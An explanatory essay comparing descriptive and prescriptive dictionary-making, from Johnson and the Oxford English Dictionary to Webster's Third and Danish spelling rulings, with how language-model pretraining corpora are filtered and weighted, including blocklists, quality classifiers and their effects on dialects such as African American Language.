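# Describing human language versus prescribing it in pretraining and post-training

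## How dictionaries treat usage, and how language models are trained

Describing a language means recording how people use it without judging that use, while prescribing means requiring or forbidding a form regardless of how people use it. Dictionary-makers have argued for some three hundred years about which is their job. Most today would call themselves describers, though with important reservations.

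Developers train a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text in an enormous collection that people mostly wrote for other purposes. In post-training, developers push it toward answers that someone approves of. The first stage looks like describing English and the second like prescribing it. Dictionaries are a good place to start testing that comparison, because lexicographers met many of the same difficulties early and named several of them.

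### From Johnson to the Oxford dictionary

The argument over whether to describe or prescribe usage is older than the famous English dictionaries. In *A Functional Approach to the Choice between Descriptive, Prescriptive and Proscriptive Lexicography*, Bergenholtz and Gouws (2010) describe a 1723 exchange between two German professors. Michael Richey feared that the uneducated majority would impose their faulty expressions on everyone else, and he wanted careful corrections that any reasonable person would adopt. Johann Albert Fabricius answered that nobody had ever made a language out of a grammar book. He held that languages change all the time and that descriptions have to follow usage. He wanted scholars to collect the speech of educated and uneducated people alike, though he admitted this would be immense work. Bergenholtz and Gouws add that Fabricius himself wrote faultless German.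 He would surely have corrected a pupil who left the *r* out of *Sprache* ("language"). Neither man made clear where a mistake ends and a variant begins.

Samuel Johnson at first wanted his dictionary to prescribe usage. *The Plan of a Dictionary of the English Language* (1747), a letter to the Earl of Chesterfield, whom Johnson hoped to win as a patron, lists among its aims "to fix the English language", by which he meant to stop it from changing. He planned to mark words he considered barbarous with "some note of infamy" so that writers could root them out. He found offenders even among eminent writers, including Pope, Addison, and Dryden, who had written "worser".

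Johnson is less sure of his authority in the *Plan* than its reputation suggests. He had wondered whether a lexicographer should settle questions of propriety or only state them and show "the suffrages on each side" (the votes). Chesterfield's opinion persuaded him to settle them, and he called this power a "vicarious jurisdiction", borrowed from Chesterfield. He also asked who would judge the judges, and answered that Alexander Pope, by then dead, had chosen many of the authors whom the dictionary would quote. Johnson seems to have known that this was a weak basis for ruling on a whole language.

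Eight years of work changed Johnson's mind about how much a dictionary could do. In his *Preface to the Dictionary* (1755), he laughed at the lexicographer who imagines that a book "can embalm his language", and compared the efforts of the French and Italian academies to whipping the wind. When some of his quotations fitted two senses of a word equally well, he declined the blame, since he did "not form, but register the language". But he still held to the older ambition of correcting the language. In the same preface, he wrote that every language has absurdities that the lexicographer has a duty "to correct or proscribe". He entered many foreign borrowings chiefly to warn people against using them.

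Johnson worked from books, so he missed most of the vocabulary of miners, sailors and merchants. He defended the gap by calling much of that vocabulary "fugitive cant" and unworthy of preservation, so the omission was partly a judgment and partly a result of where he had looked. He also discovered that he had accidentally collected no quotation for the word *sea*, because he had passed over common words while gathering examples, confident that he would meet them again. Somebody who only consults the finished dictionary can't tell which gaps were deliberate and which were accidental.

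A century later, in June 1857, the Philological Society in London appointed a small committee to collect English words that existing dictionaries had missed, with a supplement in mind. In November a committee member, the clergyman Richard Chenevix Trench, read two papers that asked for much more. In *On some deficiencies in our English dictionaries*, Trench argued that a dictionary is an inventory of the language and that its maker should not select only the good words: "He is a historian of it, not a critic." His model was Liddell and Scott's Greek dictionary, whose editors tried to record every known Greek word, good or bad. He argued that English words could be collected this completely only "by reading all books", and he imagined volunteers drawing a "sweep-net" over the whole of English literature. By the end of the year 77 people had volunteered. In January 1858 the Society gave up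 the supplement and approved a new dictionary, which became the *Oxford English Dictionary*. Peter Gilliver, one of that dictionary's editors, recounts this history in a 2007 anniversary note for the Society.

Trench thought a lexicographer could call a word needless, affected or badly put together, but should not leave it out, according to Murray Scriptorium's *Standards of ‘correct’ English*, an essay on a website about the dictionary's chief editor, James Murray. Murray inherited that compromise in 1879 and never quite resolved the tension in it. After the first part of the dictionary appeared in 1884, a reader complained about the entry for *advertisemental*. Murray replied that the dictionary did not advise anyone to use the word: "it merely records the fact that such has been said". He told another correspondent that he was only the historian of the language and not its judge, but in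 the same letter he judged the words he had been sent, saying that *evolenter* could only be the work of "an illiterate person". He also promised a botanist that he would treat *cocoa* as an incorrect spelling for the coconut palm, although scientists and laypeople both used it.

The dictionary's coverage also had limits. In February 1884, a reviewer in The Spectator noted with approval that the new dictionary included all the dialects of English up to 1500, but after that only the one that became the standard variety, the form that schools, publishers and officials treat as correct. A speaker of Yorkshire dialect in 1700 was as much a user of English as anyone in London. The decision to leave out most such speech may have been sensible, even unavoidable, but it did not follow from the evidence of how people used English.

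### The quarrel over Webster's Third

The most public fight over how dictionaries should treat usage began in the United States in September 1961, when the G. & C. Merriam Company published *Webster's Third New International Dictionary*. The historian Herbert Morton wrote that its 1934 predecessor "did not provoke controversies, it settled them". The new editor, Philip Gove, added 100,000 words and cut 250,000 entries, many of them proper names. He also dropped several labels, including "colloquial", "incorrect", "improper" and "erroneous".

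Newspapers focused on *ain't*. The 1934 edition had marked the word "illiterate". Gove's entry described it as "disapproved by many and more common in less educated speech", but also reported that many cultivated speakers in most parts of the country used it in conversation, especially in the phrase *ain't I*. *The Globe and Mail* of Toronto predicted that the entry would comfort the ignorant. *The New York Times* accused the publisher of surrendering to a permissive school that equates good English with whatever is popular, and most of the paper's editors decided to keep using the 1934 edition. The historian Jacques Barzun called the dictionary "the longest political pamphlet ever put together by a party", and Dwight Macdonald attacked it at length in *The New Yorker*.

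Gove's defence, as reported in *Does Johnson's Prescriptive Approach Still Have a Role to Play* (Gouws and Potgieter, 2010), was that a dictionary should reflect the language and should not set its style. On that view, the old label "illiterate" for *ain't* is false if cultivated speakers say *ain't I*, even if many people would like it to be true.

Much of the criticism concerned the decline of standards in general, but the complaint about labels contains a better argument, which holds even if a dictionary should only describe usage, as Gove believed. Disapproval is also a fact about usage. Someone who writes *ain't* in a job application may be judged for it, and a person learning English needs to know that just as much as the word's meaning. Leaving out a word's reputation makes a dictionary's description less complete without making it more neutral. When the lexicographer Robert Chapman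 asked colleagues at the rival firm of Funk & Wagnalls what they thought of the book after three years of daily use, they called it a "marvelous achievement" but listed the lack of usage labels among its faults.

Oddly, *ain't* is a poor example for the critics, since Gove's entry does report that many people disapprove of the word. The argument bites on entries where a label disappeared and no such note replaced it. What it supports is fuller description, with the attitudes of speakers included. It gives no support to a return to rulings from above, which is what many of the critics wanted. (The quarrel also encouraged a competitor, *The American Heritage Dictionary*, to consult a panel of writers about disputed usages.)

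### Description, recommendation, prescription

Trench's compromise, to record everything and say what one thinks of it, is neither purely descriptive nor purely prescriptive. Lexicographers eventually gave it its own category. In 2003, Bergenholtz's *User-oriented Understanding of Descriptive, Proscriptive and Prescriptive Lexicography* sorted dictionaries by whether the editors work from evidence of usage, whether the entries agree with that evidence, and whether the editors mean to influence users.

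| Approach | Works from evidence | Agrees with the evidence | Means to influence the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | yes | yes | no |
| Recommendation | yes | yes | yes |
| Prescription | sometimes | sometimes | yes |

Bergenholtz calls recommendation "proscription", from a Latin verb for making something public. In ordinary English a proscription is a ban, and Johnson used the verb in that sense, so "recommendation" is less likely to be misread. A lexicographer who recommends records the variants people use and then advises one of them. Unlike an order, this advice appears with the evidence, so users can weigh the evidence and decide otherwise.

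A dictionary editor can prescribe openly by printing the banned form, marking it as banned and referring the user to the approved one. The editor can also just leave the banned form out. For example, the Danish word for *line* can be spelled *linie* or *linje*, and the Danish Language Council, the official authority on spelling, accepted both until November 2001, when it withdrew *linie*. The law requires pupils, students and government employees to follow the Council, and new dictionaries, printed and online, began to list only *linje*.

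Yet *linie* was the more common form. In a survey that Bergenholtz reports, 231 of 340 people (68 per cent) chose it. On the web he counted 102,886 occurrences of *linie* and 41,572 of *linje*, so the banned spelling made up 71.2 per cent. (One sentence in his article swaps the two spellings, but his table and his later article with Gouws both give *linie* as the banned one.) Most readers of Danish will come across *linie* in a text, but if they look it up in a new dictionary, they will find no entry, not even one that marks it as wrong. Bergenholtz and Gouws treat this as a practical failure, since the person most likely to need help gets none when the editors remove the only spelling that would lead them to the entry.

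The Council made a more extreme decision about the word for a power station that also supplies heat. The only spelling it permitted had two hyphens, and this appeared in six of about 5,600 web occurrences. The spelling with no hyphen, *kraftvarmeværk*, accounted for 98.3 per cent.

Users of any dictionary, not just Danish ones, cannot recognize prescription by omission from the entries alone, because the entries don't show why a form is missing. The editors may have banned the form, as with *linie*. They may have meant to describe the language but left out misspellings and slang as not worth the space. They may have printed only the form they recommend, or overlooked something, as Johnson did with *sea*. Bergenholtz and Gouws ask editors to tell users which of these applies. In his earlier article, Bergenholtz is harsher about dictionaries whose introductions conceal an intention to change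 the language, a practice he calls a way to "seduce the user". He also points out that many entries in a prescriptive dictionary match ordinary usage, but the user cannot know which ones.

*The Danish Internet Dictionary* provides an example of recommendation. It recommended the spelling *bevislig*, "demonstrable", over its rival *beviselig*. When a user asked why, the editors counted 9,180 occurrences of *bevislig* and 1,900 of *beviselig*, so they could add the reason that most people write it this way. For the negative, "not demonstrable", they had recommended *ubeviselig*, with the extra *e*, and the count supported that too, 2,208 to 448. The recommendations follow usage, even though this gives the two words different stems.

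The editors made their recommendation first and checked the figures afterwards, when someone asked. The figures supported the recommendation. If they hadn't, the editors would have had to change the advice or find a legitimate reason for it other than frequency. Gouws and Potgieter, for example, allow a lexicographer to follow the choice of informed users, which can differ from the most common usage. This raises the question of who counts as informed.

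Recommending a form because it is common is not neutral either. Bergenholtz and Gouws observe that telling people to write as most people have written so far turns the existing description into a prescription. When writers follow that advice, the next count shows a larger majority for the recommended form.

### Labels, and the authority of dictionaries

No dictionary can be purely descriptive or purely prescriptive, if only because lexicographers have to select what to record. Murray once sat in a meeting of a learned society where eminent physicists pronounced *gaseous* in six different ways; the Oxford dictionary eventually recorded two. A lexicographer has to "draw the line somewhere", he wrote, and wherever the line falls, it excludes somebody's usage. Even a single sentence can't always be classified as descriptive or prescriptive. Bergenholtz and Gouws quote a note in a learner's dictionary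 which explains that *homework* has no plural and tells the learner to use a singular verb after it. A reader could reasonably take this note as a fact about English or as an order.

Dictionary editors' stated aims are not a reliable guide to their practice. Burada and Sinu's *Prescriptivism in Lexicography* compares the older Oxford volumes with the great dictionary of Romanian, whose first editor, Sextil Pușcariu, began publishing in 1913. Pușcariu hoped engine drivers would give up their French technical terms, because many parts of a locomotive also exist on a farmer's wagon and already have Romanian names there. Murray, the Oxford editor, professed to describe usage, but Burada and Sinu found words in his dictionary marked as "erroneous" or "avoided by careful writers", and one that an editor dismissed as "tasteless".

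Remarks like these are one kind of usage label, a mark that records a form together with its standing. Burada and Sinu cite the linguist Edward Finegan, who places labelling on the border between description and prescription. Where a particular label falls depends on what would make it true. "Offensive" describes hearers' reactions, so the label is correct if people take offence at the word, whatever the editor feels. "Erroneous" is a judgement that evidence about speakers cannot establish unless someone has first decided what counts as an error. "Nonstandard" falls between the two. One can check whether a form lies outside the standard variety, but that variety is the product of earlier rulings by schools and publishers, and most people hear the label as a warning.

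Dictionary users take descriptions of usage as rules because they come to a dictionary for a ruling. Burada and Sinu's survey of the literature cites the linguist Anne Curzan, who finds that users and reviewers still treat dictionaries as largely prescriptive, however firmly the prefaces deny it, and Fredric Dolezal, who adds that users want authoritative answers, not just answers. Even official bodies disappoint them by accepting more than one form. The Afrikaans Language Commission accepts both *ver* and *vêr* for "far", and both *weereens* and *weer eens* for "once again". According to Gouws and Potgieter, native speakers who look these up often complain that the dictionary gave them a choice when they wanted the correct form. Bergenholtz and Gouws infer that readers and writers need different dictionaries.

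Writers consult dictionaries and write accordingly, so a dictionary can change the usage it describes. Laurence Urdang, a defender of pure description, compared the lexicographer to a mapmaker, whose job does not include moving rivers, but a map has no such effect on a river. *The Chicago Manual of Style*, which many American publishers follow, sends writers to Merriam-Webster's dictionaries for spelling and normally adopts whichever variant is listed first. Two spellings have to appear in some order, so a dictionary editor who only meant to list both has in effect chosen one for a good part of American publishing.

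### The case of "irregardless"

The disputed word *irregardless* means the same as *regardless*. It probably began as a blend of *regardless* and *irrespective*. The usual objection is that *ir-* and *-less* both negate, so the word should mean the opposite of *regardless*, but speakers have never used it that way.

*Irregardless* is older than its critics tend to assume. It appeared in a newspaper in Charleston, South Carolina, in June 1795. By 1923 it was controversial enough for the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, to run an article on whether there was such a word. *Webster's* of 1934 entered it as an erroneous or humorous form of *regardless*. The 1961 edition also includes it, and it is now common in general dictionaries, most of which define it as "regardless" and label it "nonstandard" or something similar. Merriam-Webster also advises readers to "Use regardless instead."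 *The Chicago Manual of Style* calls the word an error.

The treatments of *irregardless* therefore range from description to prescription. The definition and the date are description, and "nonstandard" is a usage label. Merriam-Webster's advice is a recommendation, since the dictionary still lists the word and its meaning for anyone who wants it. Chicago's verdict is prescription. Trench's principle settles the question in the *Literary Digest*, because people say the word and understand it, so it belongs in the inventory. The label helps with the separate question of whether to use the word in a letter to a bank.

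### Use and mention

The Australian linguist Pam Peters noticed in 2004 that natural examples of *irregardless* are rare in collections of written and spoken English. Far more often, somebody brings the word up to call it incorrect. Philosophers and linguists distinguish between using a word to say something, as in "we left irregardless of the rain", and mentioning it to talk about the word itself, as in "*irregardless* is nonstandard". Anyone who counts both together will get a wrong idea of how many people talk that way.

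A dictionary mostly mentions words rather than using them, so lexicographers can record slurs. Using a slur insults someone, but an editor who enters it, explains whom it targets and marks it as offensive informs readers without insulting anyone. The older Oxford volumes that Burada and Sinu studied contain such entries, with definitions like "a vulgarly offensive name for a Jew". Because the warning is part of the definition, readers cannot learn what the word means without also learning that it is offensive.

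Even when a dictionary only mentions a word, people can find it painful or distasteful to see that word in print, and editors have acted on that feeling. The Oxford supplement of 1933 left out the sexual sense of *lesbianism* because it offended the chief lexicographer, over the protests of some of his colleagues, although the same supplement listed *homosexuality* for the first time. Readers also tend to take mention as approval, which is partly why they treat dictionaries as authorities. Murray's correspondent saw *advertisemental* in a dictionary and concluded that he was supposed to say it.

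### The two stages of training

The developers of a language model begin, as Trench did, with a very large amount of text. This corpus, from which the model learns, typically includes web pages, books and computer code. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones; *irregardless* might become *ir*, *regard* and *less*. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next.

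Pretraining adjusts those numbers. The training program feeds the model a passage from the corpus and compares the model's probabilities with the token that followed. It then changes the numbers slightly so that the actual token would have received a higher probability, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The only standard is what the writer wrote next. Nobody marks a continuation as good English or bad, true or false, kind or cruel. If people in the corpus write *irregardless of the weather*, training raises the probability of *irregardless* in similar sentences, and if they write that *irregardless* is not a word, it raises the probability of that remark too.

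The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably do what a person asks. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions, because many web pages contain lists of questions.

Post-training turns the base model, which was trained to predict likely continuations of text, into an assistant trained to give replies its developers approve of. Developers commonly start by writing or collecting good replies to requests and training the model to predict them. Next, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a separate model that scores any answer, and they adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. They also use written rules, sometimes as instructions to the human raters and sometimes as a document that another model applies when it rates answers. For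 mathematics and programming, a simple automatic check can replace the rater.

The hypothesis is that pretraining describes usage and post-training prescribes it, and both claims can be tested. If pretraining describes usage, a base model should produce *irregardless* about as often as people do and in the same contexts, and nobody should have chosen the training texts according to an idea of good English. If post-training prescribes usage, it should push the model toward approved forms even where most people write something else.

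Even before any experiment, there is reason to doubt both that pretraining is description and that post-training is prescription. Developers select and filter the training text, and a filter may work just as the Danish editors' omission of *linie* did, with nothing in the finished model to show what is missing. Post-training may be closer to recommendation, if the other variants remain available to anyone who asks for them. The deepest difference between a dictionary and a language model is that a dictionary mentions words, while a model has to use them. A dictionary lists *irregardless* in an entry with a date, a meaning and a label. A language model has no entries. When someone asks it for a letter to a bank, it writes either *irregardless* or *regardless*, with no label beside the word. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model has nonetheless learned what the label records,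 so that it can explain the word's standing when asked and choose accordingly when not.

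## How text is selected for pretraining

Trench wanted volunteers to read every book in English. Language model developers have come closer to that kind of coverage than his volunteers did, because software can fetch web pages without anyone reading them. Most developers start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages.

A volunteer for the Oxford dictionary chose a book and then picked sentences from it. Corpus builders work in the opposite order: they take pages wholesale, decide afterwards what to throw out, and throw out nearly everything. Commercial developers seldom publish the details, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, does. Its technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) counts the web documents left after each step:

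| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Crawl, 104 snapshots up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| After rules on web address, length, symbols, repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near copies and repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mixture | 3.15 billion |

About one document in eighty remained after filtering. Many of the others were copies or spam, so less real usage was lost than this ratio implies. But somebody wrote the rule behind each cut, and any of those rules may reflect its writer's idea of good English.

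### Extraction and language identification

A web page arrives as code, with its text scattered among menus, buttons and notices. Extraction software strips the code and estimates which text is the page's content. This can remove written English that few people would miss, such as "Accept all cookies". Converting the page to plain text also removes italics, which is easier to overlook. Writers conventionally use italics to show that they are only mentioning a word.

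Simple rules then remove whatever doesn't look like prose. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) audited an influential early example, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which came from a single crawl of April 2019. Its makers kept only lines that had at least three words and ended in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, and only pages that had at least five sentences. The aim was to remove text that was not natural English, but plenty of natural English has no full stop, including many text messages and much poetry.

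Next, a program estimates the probability that a page is in English, and the corpus's builders choose how high it must be for the page to be kept. C4 required at least 0.99, while FineWeb, a large English corpus from 2024, accepts 0.65. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that about 40 per cent of the documents in Common Crawl meet the lower threshold. C4 and FineWeb use different programs, so their thresholds aren't strictly comparable.

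This works well for a newspaper article but badly for short texts and closely related varieties, where the text alone often cannot determine one correct label (*How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?*, 2026). *CHALIS* (2026), a test set for such cases, includes the sentence *Je to obrovský problém* ("It is a huge problem"), which is correct in both Czech and Slovak. One of the most frequent errors in web corpora is labeling text in a smaller language as its more prominent relative. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) found that requiring several programs to agree made the labels more precise but substantially reduced coverage of languages with little text online.

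Some builders test for language again after this step. In *CORTEX* (2026), the model that scores pages for quality also gives lower scores to text outside the target language, an "implicit final language purity check". A page where a bilingual family switches between English and Spanish would therefore score lower in an English corpus built this way. The Oxford editors made a comparable exclusion when they left out most dialect after 1500, but a reviewer could find and report that exclusion, which hardly anybody can do for a score inside a pipeline.

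### Removing copies

The web contains many duplicate pages, and training on the same page hundreds of times wastes computing power. *Olmo 3* describes three passes for removing duplicates. The first removed exact copies, which made up 67 per cent of the documents. The second removed near copies, such as one article on several sites with different headers, and kept the most recent version. The third cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, roughly 80 English words, leaving at least one occurrence of each.

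Of all the steps, removing copies has the least to do with good English. It reflects a judgment that repetition is not evidence of usage. This matters for anyone who counts words on the web, as Bergenholtz did with *linie* and *linje*, because a notice copied onto a thousand pages adds a thousand occurrences that all come from one writer. Removing such copies probably makes a corpus a better record of what people choose to write. Proverbs and catchphrases, which people do repeat, are mostly too short for the third pass to remove.

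### Word blocklists

C4 also excludes every page containing any word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list began as a way to keep such words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions. A crude list is good enough for that, since a missing suggestion only makes the user type a few more letters, but that doesn't make it good enough for deciding which pages count as English.

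Going by the sizes that Dodge and colleagues report, the blocklist removed 30 million of 395 million pages, under 8 per cent, but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens, or 21 per cent. The deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 deleted pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, with 31 per cent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. Among the identity terms they checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to trigger deletion. In a small sample of deleted pages that they read, 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

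Dodge and colleagues also estimated how much of each variety of English the blocklist removed, using a statistical model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. The blocklist removed 42 per cent of the pages that the model assigned to African American English, 32 per cent of those it assigned to Hispanic-aligned English, and 6.2 per cent of those it assigned to White-aligned English. They advised against using any blocklist to filter web text.

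Several newer corpora block web addresses, either as well as or instead of filtering by the words on the page. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words in the address. The UT1 collection is a popular source for such lists. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) explains that the collection is usually used to control internet access in schools. Its categories include gambling and blogs as well as adult sites. *FLUX* (2026) rejects any site listed in any category, which removes only 0.26 per cent of its tokens.

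Other filters still count profane words but allow a few. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a mainly German corpus in which a page fails only if more than one word in two hundred is profane. The rule is meant to spare pages with isolated swear words. It is a clear improvement on C4, but it favours longer texts, since a 150-word post fails with one listed word while a 1,000-word article passes with four.

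### Why a blocklist removes criticism along with the slur

A blocklist filter removes any page that contains a listed string of letters, whether the writer uses the word or mentions it. If a slur is on the list, the filter removes insults that use it, but also news reports that quote the insult, essays on why nobody should say it, and dictionary entries that mark it as offensive. It keeps pages that express contempt in unlisted words.

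When the Danish dictionaries omitted *linie*, the Council's ruling was still available elsewhere. A blocklist goes further by removing both the word and the text that explains its standing. A model trained on the remaining text has less evidence about why the word hurts people, which is presumably what the list's makers would most have wanted it to learn.

A classifier that reads whole sentences can still mistake quoting a statement for making it, though it should do better than a list. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested models on pairs of texts, each made up of a hateful or false statement and a reply that quoted or echoed it to oppose it. GPT-4, the best model they tested, mistook 20 per cent of the replies to hate speech for uses of the hateful language, and made the same kind of error on 23 per cent of the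 replies to misinformation.

These mistakes carried over into moderation. GPT-4 labelled 8.9 per cent of the replies that opposed hatred as hateful, and Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, flagged about 20 per cent on two of its three scores. GPT-4 condemned 15.8 per cent of the harmless replies in which it had confused use with mention, against 4.5 per cent of those in which it had not. It also flagged 25 per cent of the replies to misinformation that contained quotation marks and 10 per cent of those that didn't, even though quotation marks ought to help. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote word for word when the original wording is severe.

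Explaining the distinction to GPT-4, giving it examples and telling it to reason step by step reduced wrongful flags on replies to hate speech from 8.9 to 1.6 per cent. Correct detection of real hate speech fell from 80 to 78 per cent. These models are now old, and current ones very likely make fewer such errors.

The obstacle for corpus builders is the cost of reasoning through 250 billion pages one at a time. *Olmo 3* replaced its topic classifiers with much simpler and faster ones that rely largely on the words and short phrases on a page, which gives them little basis for distinguishing use from mention. For its smaller collection of about 156 million academic PDFs, *Olmo 3* did have a language model read the first page of each to look for private information, so careful reading is possible at that scale if builders think it is worth the money.

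### Quality classifiers

After filtering pages with rules, many builders rank the remaining pages by quality. For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish reference texts it considered good from random web pages, then used the classifier to score crawled pages by their resemblance to the reference texts. These texts served as examples of good writing, much like the authors Johnson used for his dictionary, many of whom Pope had chosen.

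In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt that filter from its published description, using Wikipedia, books and pages linked from popular Reddit posts as examples of good text. They ran it on 910,000 articles from student newspapers at 1,410 US high schools. Newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated places scored higher. Each effect was small. A doubling of local house prices, or a 17-percentage-point rise in the share of adults with degrees, corresponded to one extra percentage point in average score. Together, all the factors explained 14 per cent of the variation between schools.

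The filter measured how closely a text resembled the reference texts. Opinion pieces with words like *I* and *you* scored 5 points lower than those without, and pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. Neither difference seems to reflect quality. The filter also gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news sources, and it scored Pulitzer-winning plays and poetry below amateur fan fiction.

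Current classifiers use different reference texts. *Olmo 3* names OpenHermes, UltraChat, WildChat and ELI5 as its sets of good examples. The first two consist mostly of exchanges that OpenAI's models generated, the third records conversations between ChatGPT and its users, and the last comes from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A web page therefore scores well if it reads like a helpful answer. One would expect this standard in post-training, but it is already used to select text for pretraining.

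Some linguists see filtering as an expression of standard language ideology, the belief that one variety of a language is inherently better or more correct than the others. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, 2026) treats filtering as one of the mechanisms that make some varieties look normal. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) likewise argues that ideology enters a dataset when texts are selected. A classifier with Wikipedia as its model of good text will mark down casual writing even if nobody on the data team holds this belief, though how much depends on the filter. *AboutMe* (2024), which scored websites by what their owners wrote about themselves, found that many filters shared patterns by social role and region, but also differed because of their choice of reference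 texts.

### Which varieties reach current corpora

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest evidence on a single variety. The researchers searched twelve open corpora for African American Language, which many Black Americans speak and which has its own rules, such as the habitual *be* in "he be driving". In most of the corpora, it made up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of documents. The highest share was in a lightly filtered corpus. The share was 0.0009 per cent in FineWeb-Edu, a baseline corpus that keeps only educational pages.

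These figures come from the same tweet-trained model that Dodge and colleagues used, and it makes many mistakes. Three native speakers read 1,054 of the texts and found features of the variety in only 23 per cent of those the model was most certain about. Many of the others were lists of search terms or names of rappers. The true share may well be even lower, and the 42 per cent deletion rate from the C4 audit deserves some caution too.

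The readers also judged that 51 per cent of the C4 texts that did show such features probably did not come from native speakers. Most of these looked machine-made, and some came from company accounts imitating the style ("Ball out by clicking the link below"). A lexicographer would discard such citations, but a model in pretraining learns from them as it does from any other text.

Deas and colleagues then ran sixteen modern filters for language, toxicity and quality on equal samples of African American Language and mainstream White English. Thirteen gave the African American texts lower scores, so the move from blocklists to classifiers may have reduced the imbalance but has not removed it. In a second test, most of the filters scored transcripts of ordinary African American conversation above tweets and song lyrics. But few such transcripts exist online for a filter to keep, which leaves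 a gap similar to the one left by Johnson's reliance on books.

More prestigious varieties are also represented unequally. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, counted occurrences of 1,813 pairs of American and British forms in six corpora. The American share ranged from 73 per cent (Wikipedia) to 87 per cent (a collection of books) for spelling, and from 61 to 75 per cent for vocabulary. Filtering may not be the cause, since Americans may simply publish more online. If so, the corpora accurately describe the English of the web, but the web is a poor sample of English speakers. The C4 audit found only 0.03 per cent as many pages hosted in Nigeria as in the United States, though the real gap is smaller because many Nigerian sites use servers abroad.

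Linguists design a corpus when they want a fair sample of a language. The International Corpus of English, for example, collects material from each country separately. The cleaned version in *DiaLLM* (2026) covers 18 varieties in about 20 million tokens, with more text from India and from Nigeria than from the United States. The Olmo 3 mixture is some 300,000 times as large, and nobody knows how to design a sample of that size.

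### How much each source counts

Finally, builders decide how often the model will see each kind of text. The Olmo team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, tested them, and calculated which mixture should score best. The tests emphasised science, mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and the chosen mixture gave much more weight to web pages on science and software. Within each topic, the team could drop the lowest-scoring pages and repeat the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. Computer code makes up 1.5 per cent of the available tokens and 6.9 per cent of the final mixture.

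Dictionary editors also weight their sources, taking more quotations from some authors than from others to give a better picture of the language, or of the part they respect. *Olmo 3* bases its weights on test results, regardless of how people write.

After the main corpus, the model trains on another 100 billion tokens in a shorter phase that developers call midtraining. More than half of that text is synthetic, meaning that programs generated or reworked it, and about 6 per cent consists of instructions with model answers. The finished base model has therefore already been trained on examples of how an assistant responds.

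### "Irregardless" in a filtered corpus

An invented example shows how such choices affect a single word. Suppose a crawl contains 1,000 uses of *regardless* or *irregardless*, 900 in edited text and 100 in casual text. A filter keeps all of the edited text and a random fifth of the casual text.

| | Before: contexts | Before: *irregardless* | After: contexts | After: *irregardless* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
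| Edited | 900 | 1 | 900 | 1 |
| Casual | 100 | 9 | 20 | 1.8 on average |
| All | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 920 | 2.8 (0.3%) |

The word is now less than a third as common as it was, though no speaker has changed how they use it. If the developers train the model on the edited text twice, its share drops to about 0.2 per cent (3.8 in 1,820).

The rate within casual text is still 9 per cent, so a model that learns to recognize casual writing could in principle learn how common the word is there, but from a fifth of the evidence. This holds only because the filter chose among casual pages at random. A classifier that goes by vocabulary may give a page a lower score for containing *irregardless*, which would also reduce the rate within casual text. A blocklist that included the word would remove every use of it, along with the notes that call it nonstandard.

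The original 1 per cent isn't the true figure either, because it depends on a crawl in which edited text outnumbers casual text nine to one. If the two were equally common, the same writers with the same habits would produce a figure of about 4.6 per cent. A corpus can only show how often people use a word in a particular mixture of situations, which either someone chooses or the web happens to produce.

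### The case for filtering

Defenders of filtering argue first that some selection is inevitable, and I think they are right. Gururangan and colleagues, who criticize the GPT-3 filter, agree, because nobody can draw a random sample of everything people write and say. Murray also had to decide what to include. An unfiltered crawl would describe English less accurately because spam, templates and copies would dominate it. Even C4, which was filtered, drew more text from Google's patent site than from any other site. More than a tenth of those patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so much of their English text was probably machine-translated.

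Second, filtering makes better models. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) called it an open question whether quality filters help, but the evidence is now stronger. In trials on small models, the mixture of web topics in *Olmo 3* improved predictions of correct answers on 41 of 54 tasks and made predictions only slightly worse on the other 13. Repeating the best pages also worked better than simply keeping the top quarter. However, *AboutMe* cites an earlier experiment in which discarding too much text lowered a model's performance.

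These gains are real, but they were measured on particular tests. Deas and colleagues point out that the usual tests are unlikely to contain any African American Language, so a filter could remove all of it without lowering the score. Developers may also filter for reasons other than ability, such as changing how the finished model behaves or complying with state rules on training text. Any of these aims can justify a filter, but none of them makes the filtered corpus a record of how people write.

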